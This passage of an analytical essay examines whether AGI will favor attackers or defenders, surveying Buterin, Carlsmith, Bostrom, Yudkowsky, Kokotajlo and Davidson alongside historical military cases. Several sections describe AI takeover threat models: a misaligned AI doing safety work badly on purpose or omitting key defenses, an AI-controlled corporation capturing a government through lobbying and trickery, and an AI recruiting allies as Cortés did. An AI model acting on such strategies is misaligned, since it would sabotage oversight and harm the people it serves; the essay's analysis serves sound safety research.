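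Buterin was most convinced by the criticism that the program in his 2023 essay might need half a century, while AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. One of the two ways he suggests to gain time is legal liability for the harm AI does. This liability could extend to the owners of equipment that a hostile AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it.

If that weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless they receive new signatures every week from three international bodies. This would give those bodies some of the central control he otherwise wants to avoid, although the requirement would apply to everyone equally. He regards both measures as temporary, because what takes a supercomputer now will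 probably run on a laptop in five years.

AI could also do much of the defensive work. Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), suggests using it to find and fix software flaws, watch for rogue AIs, block manipulation and develop vaccines, as well as to study alignment. Competition from ordinary AIs would also leave a rogue AI fewer easy ways to make money. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AIs help build still more capable AIs. In the other, they help people make the next generation safe. He wants the second to outpace the first or help slow it down.

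An invented example shows why slowing down can help so much. Suppose the best AI has a capability of 100 on some scale and people can safely handle 120. Capability doubles every year, while the safe limit grows by half each year. The AI passes the limit after about eight months. If developers first paused capability growth for a year while safety work continued at the same rate, the limit would rise to 180, and the AI wouldn't pass it until about three years from the start. The real gain would be smaller because, as Carlsmith notes, a pause also stops improvement in the AIs that do the safety work.

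He thinks the most useful time to pause might be when AIs are capable enough to improve defenses radically but can't yet overpower humanity. There may be no such period, or it may pass too quickly to matter. An AI good enough to help might already be dangerous. People might be unable to judge its work, and a power-seeking AI might do it badly on purpose.

Kokotajlo warns in his comments on Buterin's essay that a misaligned AI could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Tom Davidson replied that a company could ask human experts for their own list of the fifty best ideas and compare it with the AI's list, though he doubts that a company would do this. Many AGIs may be safer than one in this respect, since an independent system could check the work.

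Defensive work can help attackers too. Carlsmith acknowledges that efforts to use AI for safety may speed up AI capabilities in general. He also notes that better computer security has a downside, because governments might want to use cyberattacks to disrupt a rival's AI project. If they couldn't, they might be left with more violent methods.

### Protection and surveillance

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves." If no single power dominates, any power that searches the whole world for threats will look like a threat to the others. A powerful AI could also take over a central defense system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it works, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armor. He would decide case by case, but for superintelligence, he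 thinks the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, whatever other defenses exist.

Even protective measures need information. Buterin imagines a city in 2042 that tracks a new virus with data from thousands of air sensors. He would protect people's privacy with techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. He rejects proposals for everyone to wear a device that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to examine, partly because the authorities who watch may be the danger.

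Cryptography can protect the privacy of people who share readings from an air sensor, but it is less useful for finding a small group that builds a weapon in secret. If one such group could do enough damage, defenders would need either protection that works against weapons they have never seen or some of the surveillance that Buterin wants to avoid.

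## The case that one system will dominate, and why it leaves the question open

Herd and Buterin disagree about defense, but both take seriously a world with several AGIs. Others expect one system, or one owner, to get so far ahead that nobody can compete. The offense-defense balance matters to their view too, because it affects whether anyone can take control, how much damage the attempt would do, and whether the winner could stay in power.

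### Why some expect a single winner

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could qualify. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Part of his evidence is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. He adds that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might make a singleton easier to create, though cryptography could make some kinds harder.

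This forecast has no date, so centuries of rivalry among AGIs would fit it. Anyone who expects AI to produce a singleton soon also has to explain how someone would get a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, discusses an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano commented that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed that a very fast jump in AI capabilities could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

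Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, expects AI capabilities to jump very quickly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he points out that AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI with an internet connection could soon do without human industry, for example by getting someone to assemble the first of a series of microscopic machines it had designed. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practice it entirely on a computer. Nobody knows how far even a superintelligence could get in molecular engineering without slow experiments.

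Yudkowsky expects the leader's lead to be enormous but brief unless the leader uses it to stop everyone else. He writes that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even without a sudden jump. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive at several points in the last 300 years, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough if everything moved that much faster. A project could build such a lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, by keeping its own discoveries secret while using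 everyone else's published ones.

He later identified a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose a field produces 10 important ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, which is a three-year lead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. If a decisive advantage takes 300 secret ideas, the leader needs another 270, and it will struggle to collect them if most of its progress comes from work that everyone can use. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning would probably have enough. Gradual progress can therefore produce a single winner, but that outcome is much less likely if the research is spread widely.

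### By attack, by growth or by agreement

A leader could defeat its rivals, outgrow them, or bind them and itself by an agreement. An attack succeeds only if offense can overcome the defenses the rivals have ready at the time, so its success depends on the length of the lead as well as the cost ratio, R.

A singleton could also form by agreement, without anyone having a lead. Bostrom's definition doesn't require one ruler or one set of aims, and he compares the variety a singleton could contain to that of a liberal democracy. A singleton could even be a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. If enough people adopted the code and could check who was obeying it, the holdouts would have a selfish reason to join. Ten governments with ten AGIs could therefore form a singleton by signing a treaty they could enforce, and AIs might form one by merging their aims. This means that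 people who predict a singleton might be describing the same world as people who predict many AGIs.

"AI 2040," a recent plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, goes some way in this direction. Lawfare describes it as a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. Openness alone wouldn't make them a singleton, but a binding agreement would need similar openness.

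How much openness a treaty would need depends on the offense-defense balance. If one hidden data center could produce an attack that nobody could stop, inspectors would have to find every data center. If the signatories could survive a cheater's first attack and then punish the cheater, the treaty could still work if inspectors missed a few. Strong offense gives governments more reason to want a treaty but makes it harder to enforce.

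### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Growth looks like the peaceful way to dominate. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output uses AGI to double its economy every year while everyone else grows by 10% a year. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and multiplies by 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82, each year. After t years it is

(1/3) × 1.82^t.

The leader's share of world output passes 50% after about 22 months, 90% after five and a half years, and 99% after about nine and a half years. By then the rest of the world produces about two and a half times its original output, but its share has fallen from 75% to 1%.

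Tom Davidson examines whether this could happen in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. He deliberately leaves out military intervention and calls his conclusions tentative. His main argument is that growth might keep accelerating after AGI. Output could pay for more AIs and robots, which are a kind of labor, and this labor would produce more output. In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ grows according to

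Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Take two economies of 60 and 40 that begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years, their sizes are 600 and 100. After 16 and a half years, they are 6,000 and about 118, and the larger one's share has risen from 60% to 98%. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period of acceleration, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much at all.

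In this model, if the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade with one another, they form an economy of 75% and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that with a lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be about 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

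A country that cut off trade to get ahead would hurt itself too, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces everyone's output to a third. Even then, an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months.

He considers copying a much more serious obstacle. In the example of the country that doubles its output every year, the others never learn how to do the same. If they learned after two years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 52%. If they learned after six months, it would stop at 31%.

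Davidson expects a lot of copying because AGI supplies thinking, while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside whichever country leads. American companies would earn more by letting their AIs advise German factories than by using them only at home. The first advanced robots might then be built in Germany and build more robots there. The American government would have to ban many of its companies' most profitable sales to prevent this. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

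Kokotajlo thinks this underrates the leader. In the comments on Davidson's essay, he argued that engineers reverse-engineering a foreign product work at human speed, however fast its designers work. Davidson answered that other countries would use AIs to copy the products. Kokotajlo replied that AIs six months behind would be much too slow if the leader was advancing at 100 times the normal pace, and that whatever they copied would probably be obsolete. He suggested that even Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, although he admitted the United States would catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power.

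By the end of the exchange, they mainly disagreed about how fast factories and robots could multiply. Whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world also depends on that speed. Davidson imagines a company that owns $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings and has nine months before its competitors catch up in AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion worth. If the company's holdings doubled every month, they would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If they doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would need more than eight and a half years to overtake the rest of the world. He now considers faster doubling more plausible, because software might improve enormously before the industrial growth began.

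### What rivals can do while they still can

Kokotajlo's claim about Israel was conditional on "no war or trade embargo." That is a lot to assume about governments that expect to end up with 1% of the world economy, since they might attack while they are still strong enough. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on racing to superintelligence, argues that if the first state to reach it would gain a decisive military advantage, and its rivals are rational enough to see this, the race itself is extremely dangerous.

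R shows when an attack could work. Take the same country, which starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its own output every year while the rest of the world's grows by 10%. Suppose, crudely, that each side can raise forces in proportion to its output, and that the rest of the world acts together.

| Cost ratio, R | When the rest of the world could overrun the leader | When the leader could overrun the rest of the world |
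|---|---|---|
| 3 (defense has the advantage) | Never, though it starts right at the threshold | After about 3 years and 8 months |
| 1 (neither has it) | In the first 22 months | After 22 months |
| ½ (offense has the advantage) | In the first 3 years | After about 8 months |

If R is 3, the leader is safe while it grows. If R is one half, there are more than two years in which each side could defeat the other by moving first, and the rivals know that they will eventually lose that chance. Strong defenses are usually a reason to expect many AGIs to coexist, but here they protect the one country that is about to outgrow all the others. Growth is likely to be a peaceful way to dominate only if the leader can defend itself.

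The rivals could wreck a few power stations and data centers, which would probably take far fewer resources than conquering a country and could slow the leader's growth enough for others to catch up. But three quarters of the world might fail to act together, and some countries might prefer a share of the leader's wealth to a war.

A company would be even easier to stop, because it is subject to a government. In Grace's reading group, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. Kokotajlo's usual scenario, which he describes in his review, avoids that fight. A corporation, probably already controlled by its AIs, gains control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery. The contest would then be over persuasion, and we could infer little from the cost of armies about who would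 win.

Even a leader with almost all of the world's output might not keep it. Davidson expects the others to catch up once the leader's technology reaches its limits, unless the leader has already claimed the resources of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader that captured much of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. Kokotajlo likewise says that the leader would eventually have to use its economic advantage to conquer others or expand into space. Other countries would still have a way to stop the expansion into space if they could block the launches or destroy the equipment.

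### Whether the first safe developer must stop everyone else

*AGI Ruin* argues that the first developer to build an AGI it can control has to carry out a pivotal act and stop all the others. Yudkowsky expects weaker and more careless developers to catch up soon, because chips and knowledge keep spreading, and he thinks one of them will eventually build an AGI that kills everyone. A safe AI that is too weak to prevent this would gain people only a little time.

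His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the processors that most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power the act would take. He also argues that no act is both weak enough for an AI to perform safely and strong enough to work, because if one existed, people could already do it.

The argument depends on the offense-defense balance. It assumes that a late, unaligned AGI could kill everyone even though earlier and better-equipped AGIs were working to protect people. If the earlier AGIs could stop it, the first developer could leave its competitors alone. The 99-to-1 argument and Buterin's defensive program are reasons to think the earlier AGIs might succeed.

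If attack is easy in general, the act is more necessary, and it is also more feasible because the developer's AGI could easily destroy other people's hardware. If defense is easy in general, the act may be impossible, but it is also less necessary. The worst case is a mixture in which people are easy to kill and data centers are hard to destroy, for example because a disease spreads fast and the computers are buried deep underground. The first developer would then have the strongest reason to stop everyone else and the least ability to do it.

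In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch agrees that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction, but he sees no reason why the first developer should have to stop them by force. Before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. A company that plans to destroy its competitors' hardware will also create a security dilemma long before it can carry out the plan, because the plan will frighten competitors, who are then likely to race harder and take more risks.

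Critch wants people to be able to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan it. That answers the worry about who should hold such power, but his proposal still requires some of the same offensive capability as Yudkowsky's. It also depends on governments moving quickly. If five more actors gain the ability to destroy the world within two years, a demonstration that leads to a law in the third year is too late.

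In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he isn't convinced that a pivotal act is the only way to prevent unaligned ones. Many smaller steps could also add up, such as the software repairs and vaccines that Carlsmith wants AIs to work on. Yudkowsky objects that such steps don't stop the next developer from destroying the world six months later. He is right if a single attack can get past all of them. But if each step makes an attack slower, more expensive or easier to notice, no single step has to be decisive.

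### Before and after someone wins

Someone could be 90% sure that there will be a single winner and still not know whether to expect a treaty or a war. Several actors might each believe they were about to win, and their failed attempts could kill a great many people without producing a singleton. Bostrom says that a catastrophic war could speed up the creation of a singleton, noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. His forecast might therefore come true as a result of the kind of catastrophe that pessimists about many AGIs predict.

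The same gap appears in Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Lawfare argues that the book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before anyone built the first superhuman AI. Both depend partly on how well people can defend themselves.

The winner would also have to stay dominant. *We should think about the pivotal act again* asks what would stop people from building new GPUs after someone had burned the old ones. The winner would probably have to keep suppressing new projects indefinitely, so a single act wouldn't be enough. If a small group could build something catastrophic in a basement, the winner would have to watch every basement. If ordinary defenses could contain such a group, the winner could leave people mostly alone, like the barely noticeable superintelligence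 Bostrom imagines, which does little more than guarantee security. Independent colonies in space would be another problem, because a world government within their reach wouldn't count as a singleton.

The winners might also split. Davidson describes 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If everyone foresaw this, they might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or its members could use AI to make promises they can't break. If the winner is a single country, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away, but only if it could defeat that half, which would have AGIs too.

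## The case from history that technology rarely decides who wins

Some scholars of war doubt that new technology often changes who can defeat whom. People usually assume that AI will, whether they expect offense to win, defense to hold or a single system to dominate. If the scholars are right, the owners of AGIs should worry less about whether AI favors attackers and more about who has the most resources, who uses them best and who has a reason to fight.

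### What the skeptics measured

In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), the political scientist Keir Lieber tested offense-defense theory on railroads, modern artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. The usual view is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders, so railroads and tanks should have favored offense, while rifles, heavy guns and nuclear weapons should have favored defense. Lieber concludes that technology occasionally favors offense or defense, but that beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

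Lieber later covered the same ground in a book, *War and the Engineers*. According to Damon Coletta's review, Lieber finds that defenders can use mobility too. A railroad, for instance, can carry reserves to a threatened border as well as an invading army across it. Soldiers can reduce the effect of firepower by taking cover, and nuclear weapons haven't ended brinkmanship, the practice of risking war to make the other side back down. Pavelec (2009), in another review, notes that Lieber looks at political outcomes as well as military ones. That matters because a weapon can decide battles without making governments any more likely to start a war.

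Four technologies are enough to show that the theory has exceptions, but not how often the balance shifts. Coletta also objects that Lieber separates equipment from the way armies organize and train to use it. Lieber defends this by arguing that powerful militaries soon find the best use for their equipment. But some take longer than others, and Germany's army spent the years between the world wars reorganizing and experimenting. Even if tanks favor neither side in the long run, an army that learns to use them a few years early can conquer its neighbors.

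Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, argues in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001) that strategic and tactical choices determine the balance more than technology does. His book *Military Power* (2004) tests a similar idea with case studies, statistics and experiments. Two of his cases turned out the opposite of what we should expect if weapons decided such battles. In Operation Michael in March 1918, German troops broke through British lines and advanced about 40 miles in a war famous for its strong defenses. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, three British armored divisions attacked after a huge air bombardment, and a deep German defense stopped them after about seven miles.

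Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can sometimes overwhelm an advantage in skill, according to a 2006 post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. The American-led coalition's technology, for example, would probably have won the 1991 Gulf War however well or badly either army fought.

Biddle takes a similar view of Ukraine. *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (Biddle 2022) describes how commentators predicted an age of defense dominance after Russia's attack on Kyiv failed in 2022. That September, Ukraine retook much of the Kharkiv region within weeks, with much the same weapons on both sides. Biddle wrote the next year that both armies had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, according to a summary by SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University. He still expects armies to keep changing, but gradually (Biddle 2023, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized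 warfare in Ukraine*). Drones have become far more numerous since he wrote, so his verdict on them may not last.

Biddle's evidence is about armies, so we can learn little from it about malware or engineered diseases. It is also less reassuring about AGI than it first appears. If skill matters more than equipment, an AI that plans and coordinates better than any human staff has the kind of advantage he considers most important, even if it fights with ordinary weapons.

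### War deaths and the bargaining range

Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) makes the broadest claim. He points to a graph of deaths in war per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies had moved from swords to tanks and airstrikes by 1940. He adds that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberattacks. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

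These figures measure how much harm people have done, not how hard it would have been to do more. Ben Stewart, commenting on the post, said that many other things affect war deaths, and that new technology can favor attack or defense without changing how often states fight. The First World War was so deadly partly because defense was strong and neither side could end it. Easy conquest might cause fewer deaths if the victims gave up quickly. Another commenter, gwern, noted that the graph can't reflect weapons nobody has used, such as the enormous bombs the physicist Edward Teller had in mind. Some societies also lost their independence during a temporary imbalance, even though the average stayed flat.

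Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers. Wei Dai replied that someone who wants to destroy the world with a disease has nothing to defend. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok adds that the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend on defense. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner will pay for any protection that costs less than the carrier. But the spending only helps if a defense exists and the targets can build it before the attack.

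*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a draft paper by Fearon (1997), offers a better measure. Fearon infers that defense had the advantage in a period if its wars were long and indecisive, and that offense did if they were short and decisive. By this test, defense was stronger in Europe from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1914, yet wars were more frequent and on average bloodier in the earlier period.

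Some of his evidence supports the usual theory. Neighbors have fought far more than distant states, and the major powers have avoided war with each other since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which he counts as favoring defense. But he also suggests that strong offense might discourage war, because it makes the outcome more extreme and rulers fear losing everything.

Suppose two equally matched rulers share territory worth 100. A war ends in a 55–45 split if defense is strong, but the winner takes all 100 if offense is strong. Ignoring losses from fighting, each ruler expects 50 on average either way. Now suppose each ruler values territory by its square root, so that every extra unit matters less than the one before. A war that only moves the border is then worth as much to each ruler as a guaranteed 49.9, and an all-or-nothing war only as much as a guaranteed 25. With strong offense, both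 rulers would therefore prefer any peaceful split between 25–75 and 75–25 to a war. Fearon calls the set of deals that both sides prefer to attacking the bargaining range, and expects war to be less likely when it is wide.

The effect disappears if striking first gives a big enough advantage. If whoever strikes first wins 90% of the time, each ruler values attacking as much as a guaranteed 81, and no division of 100 can give both of them 81. Fearon agrees that first-strike advantages make war more likely. Among AGI owners, the possibility of total defeat may therefore encourage caution as long as surprise doesn't decide the outcome. It would do less to restrain an AI that expects its developers to shut it down anyway.

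### Siege cannon and the fortresses built in answer

Stewart's first counterexample to Tabarrok is the castle, which favored defense until cannon made it obsolete. For centuries, high stone walls protected towns against much larger armies. By the mid-15th century, good siege guns could break many such walls in days or weeks. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, his mobile artillery frightened many towns into surrendering.

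Italian engineers responded with lower, thicker walls, backed by earth to absorb cannonballs, and with angled bastions that let defenders fire along every stretch of wall. By the mid-16th century, a well-built fortress could often hold out for months. Ostend lasted more than three years, from 1601 to 1604. The new walls were so expensive that Siena couldn't afford both the walls and an adequate army, and it lost its independence in 1555.

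The advantage therefore moved toward attackers and back again within about a century, which is a serious problem for the claim that technology rarely changes the balance. The fortresses did not bring peace, either. Fearon says that 18th-century princes expected siege warfare, and it was almost the only kind they fought, yet they went to war often.

The comparison with AGI fails mainly because one defeat didn't end the contest. An engineer could study the hole in another city's wall and build a better wall at home. If an AGI's first successful attack disabled every rival at once, none of them could learn from the defeat. But AGI owners would be better off than Siena in one way, because software repairs, unlike town walls, are cheap to copy.

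### The belief in attack before 1914

Jervis used Europe before 1914 as his example of leaders who wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. Van Evera points out in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) that these leaders had plenty of evidence to the contrary, including the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

Van Evera quotes the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, who concluded that better guns helped the attack. Foch calculated that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets per minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

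He left out that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can stay in a trench. Suppose that one in 50 of the defenders' bullets hits someone and the crossing takes five minutes. The slower guns would hit about 100 of the 2,000 attackers before they arrive, and the faster ones would hit about 1,000. On August 22, 1914, more than 20,000 French soldiers died, many of them in attacks of this kind.

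Van Evera argues that the belief that attackers had the advantage helped cause the First World War by making early mobilization look valuable and delay look dangerous. Many Germans also expected other states to give in to the stronger side or join it, but Britain and Belgium fought Germany. Owners of AGIs could likewise underestimate their rivals' willingness to unite against them.

But historians disagree about what the leaders believed. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders started the war because they wanted to dominate Europe, not because they feared their enemies would move first, and that they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. If Lieber is right, a correct view of the offense-defense balance would not have prevented the war. Scholars still disagree about the war's origins more than a century later, according to a discussion published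 by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of diplomacy. The war is therefore better evidence that armies can badly misjudge their weapons than that such errors cause wars.

AGIs might be better than Foch at working out what a new weapon does, but they would have to guess at whatever their rivals kept secret. A war between AGIs may also leave less time to recover from early losses. The French army survived its disastrous first attacks in 1914 and had time to dig in, but the victim of a fast cyberattack or an engineered disease might not.

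### Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts, uses three stories of European conquest in the early 16th century to argue that a small force can defeat a much larger one without vastly better technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, arranged to meet the emperor and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European troops, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

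Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience with this kind of conquest. An AI might similarly take over by advising one group of people in a conflict with another, without inventing a superweapon.

The main objection is that disease decided these conquests. One commenter argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the Spanish won, killing perhaps 60–90% of the Inca population within a few years and wrecking the Aztec army's chain of command. The commenter added that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century because Africans were immune to these diseases. Kokotajlo's best answer is Afonso, whose victories involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and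 Portugal had better ships. After reading several histories, Kokotajlo withdrew a concession he had made to the critics, and in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

Local allies are at least as important. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on the capital, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two armies may well have been about the same size. A huge rebellion led by a small Spanish force defeated the empire, and the Spanish afterwards broke their treaties with the allies who had made the victory possible.

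This is a problem for the 99-to-1 argument, which assumes that people outside the attacker's 1% will resist the attacker. At the final assault, the Spaniards were only about 1% of the force on their own side. An AI could try to recruit governments and companies in the same way, by offering each an advantage over a rival.

The comparison is weaker for AGIs that face each other. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain and had no earlier conquests to learn from, whereas the owners of rival AGIs will probably have watched each other for years and studied conquests like that of Cortés. The Spaniards could also live on local food and labor, while an AI needs chips and electricity that other people may control. The comparison fits best when a superintelligence faces people who don't yet understand what it can do.

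### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. During those four years, the United States didn't use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or stop the Soviet bomb project. People cite this as evidence that the first owner of AGI might also hold back.

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly on atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of them. In 1946, the American government proposed such control, with inspections first and the surrender of its own bombs later, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. When Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air.

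It is hard to know how much of this was restraint. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and the bombers to carry them needed bases within reach of Soviet cities. The Soviet army could have answered by occupying much of Western Europe. Americans were also tired of war, and their intelligence services thought they had more time, with 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The monopoly was an enormous technological lead but may not have been a decisive strategic advantage.

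An AGI might offer a much easier victory. A president who refused to kill millions of people to stop a rival's program might agree to disable its data centers overnight. If several countries or companies take the lead in turn, each may face the same decision, and each new leader adds to the risk that one of them will act against its rivals. If the AI itself makes the decision, Truman's reasons may not apply to it.

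### Missile defense in the 1980s

In March 1983, President Reagan announced a program to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down, partly with weapons in space. Critics feared it would upset the balance because a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike. The Soviet Union could restore its second-strike capability with more missiles and decoys, but that would prolong the arms race.

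American officials said the shield had to be cheaper to extend than to overwhelm. If stopping one more warhead costs $20 million, and adding a warhead or a convincing decoy costs $5 million, the attacker can cancel every improvement for a quarter of the price. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on research over the following decade and never built the shield Reagan had described.

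The program still affected diplomacy. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over whether to confine its research to laboratories. Coletta points out that Reagan's public rejection of mutual assured destruction still gave way to joint declarations that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He adds that negotiation and inspections can help governments understand what they would suffer if they struck first.

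A missile defense system that didn't work yet had alarmed a rival for years, and announcements about superintelligence could easily do the same. But missile defense needed rockets, satellites and tests that the other side could watch, and it ran into engineering problems that people couldn't solve. An AGI might solve those problems, and if the resulting system were mainly software, rivals might have little warning before it was ready.

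### Misjudgment, countermeasures and restraint

These cases suggest that people often misjudge the balance, and not always in the same direction. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* lists six inventions that, according to Biddle, military thinkers of the day expected to change war more than they did: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Yet by 1914, generals were underestimating the machine gun. Overestimating defense can also be dangerous. Fearon suggests that governments were slow to unite against Germany in the 1930s because they thought defense was strong.

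Countermeasures usually arrived, but the time they took varied from a few years to several generations, and some came after the important defeats.

| New threat or obstacle | What answered it | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Siege cannon | Low earth-backed walls and bastions | More than half a century |
| Trenches and machine guns on the Western Front | Small-group tactics, better-coordinated artillery, and tanks | Three and a half years |
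| Spanish cavalry in Peru | Ambushes in mountain passes | Four years, after the emperor's capture |
| The American atomic bomb | A Soviet bomb | Four years |

In Peru, Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. People who found a good defense against a hostile AI only after it had taken over the power grid could fail in a similar way. One of Tabarrok's commenters argued that even if the balance returns to equilibrium, a great deal can happen first. He said the Mongols had about 60 years before others caught up with their logistics.

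The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to conquer its rivals, so a technological lead doesn't have to end in conquest. But we can't infer from this one case how likely such restraint is, especially when others with a lead, such as Cortés, attacked as soon as they could.

### If the rivals aren't human

All these rivals were human societies of about equal intelligence, acting at human speed. This objection most weakens claims about time. In another comment on Tabarrok's post, finm pointed out that attackers gain if attack and defense both get faster but part of the defense takes a fixed time.

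Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare, while a defense takes 20 days of technical work and five days for people to approve it. The defenders are ready on day 25. If AI speeds up all the technical work by a factor of 20, the attack takes three days and the defense takes six. Attackers now win, although AI sped up both sides' technical work equally. Defenders could let their AIs act without approval, but only if they trusted the AIs.

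The objection also implies that past averages are a poor guide to a contest between a superintelligence and people. No army in Biddle's or Lieber's cases faced an enemy that outmatched its generals as an adult outmatches a small child. If anything, Kokotajlo's example of the conquistadors understates what such an enemy could do, because the conquistadors had only a modest advantage in experience and equipment.

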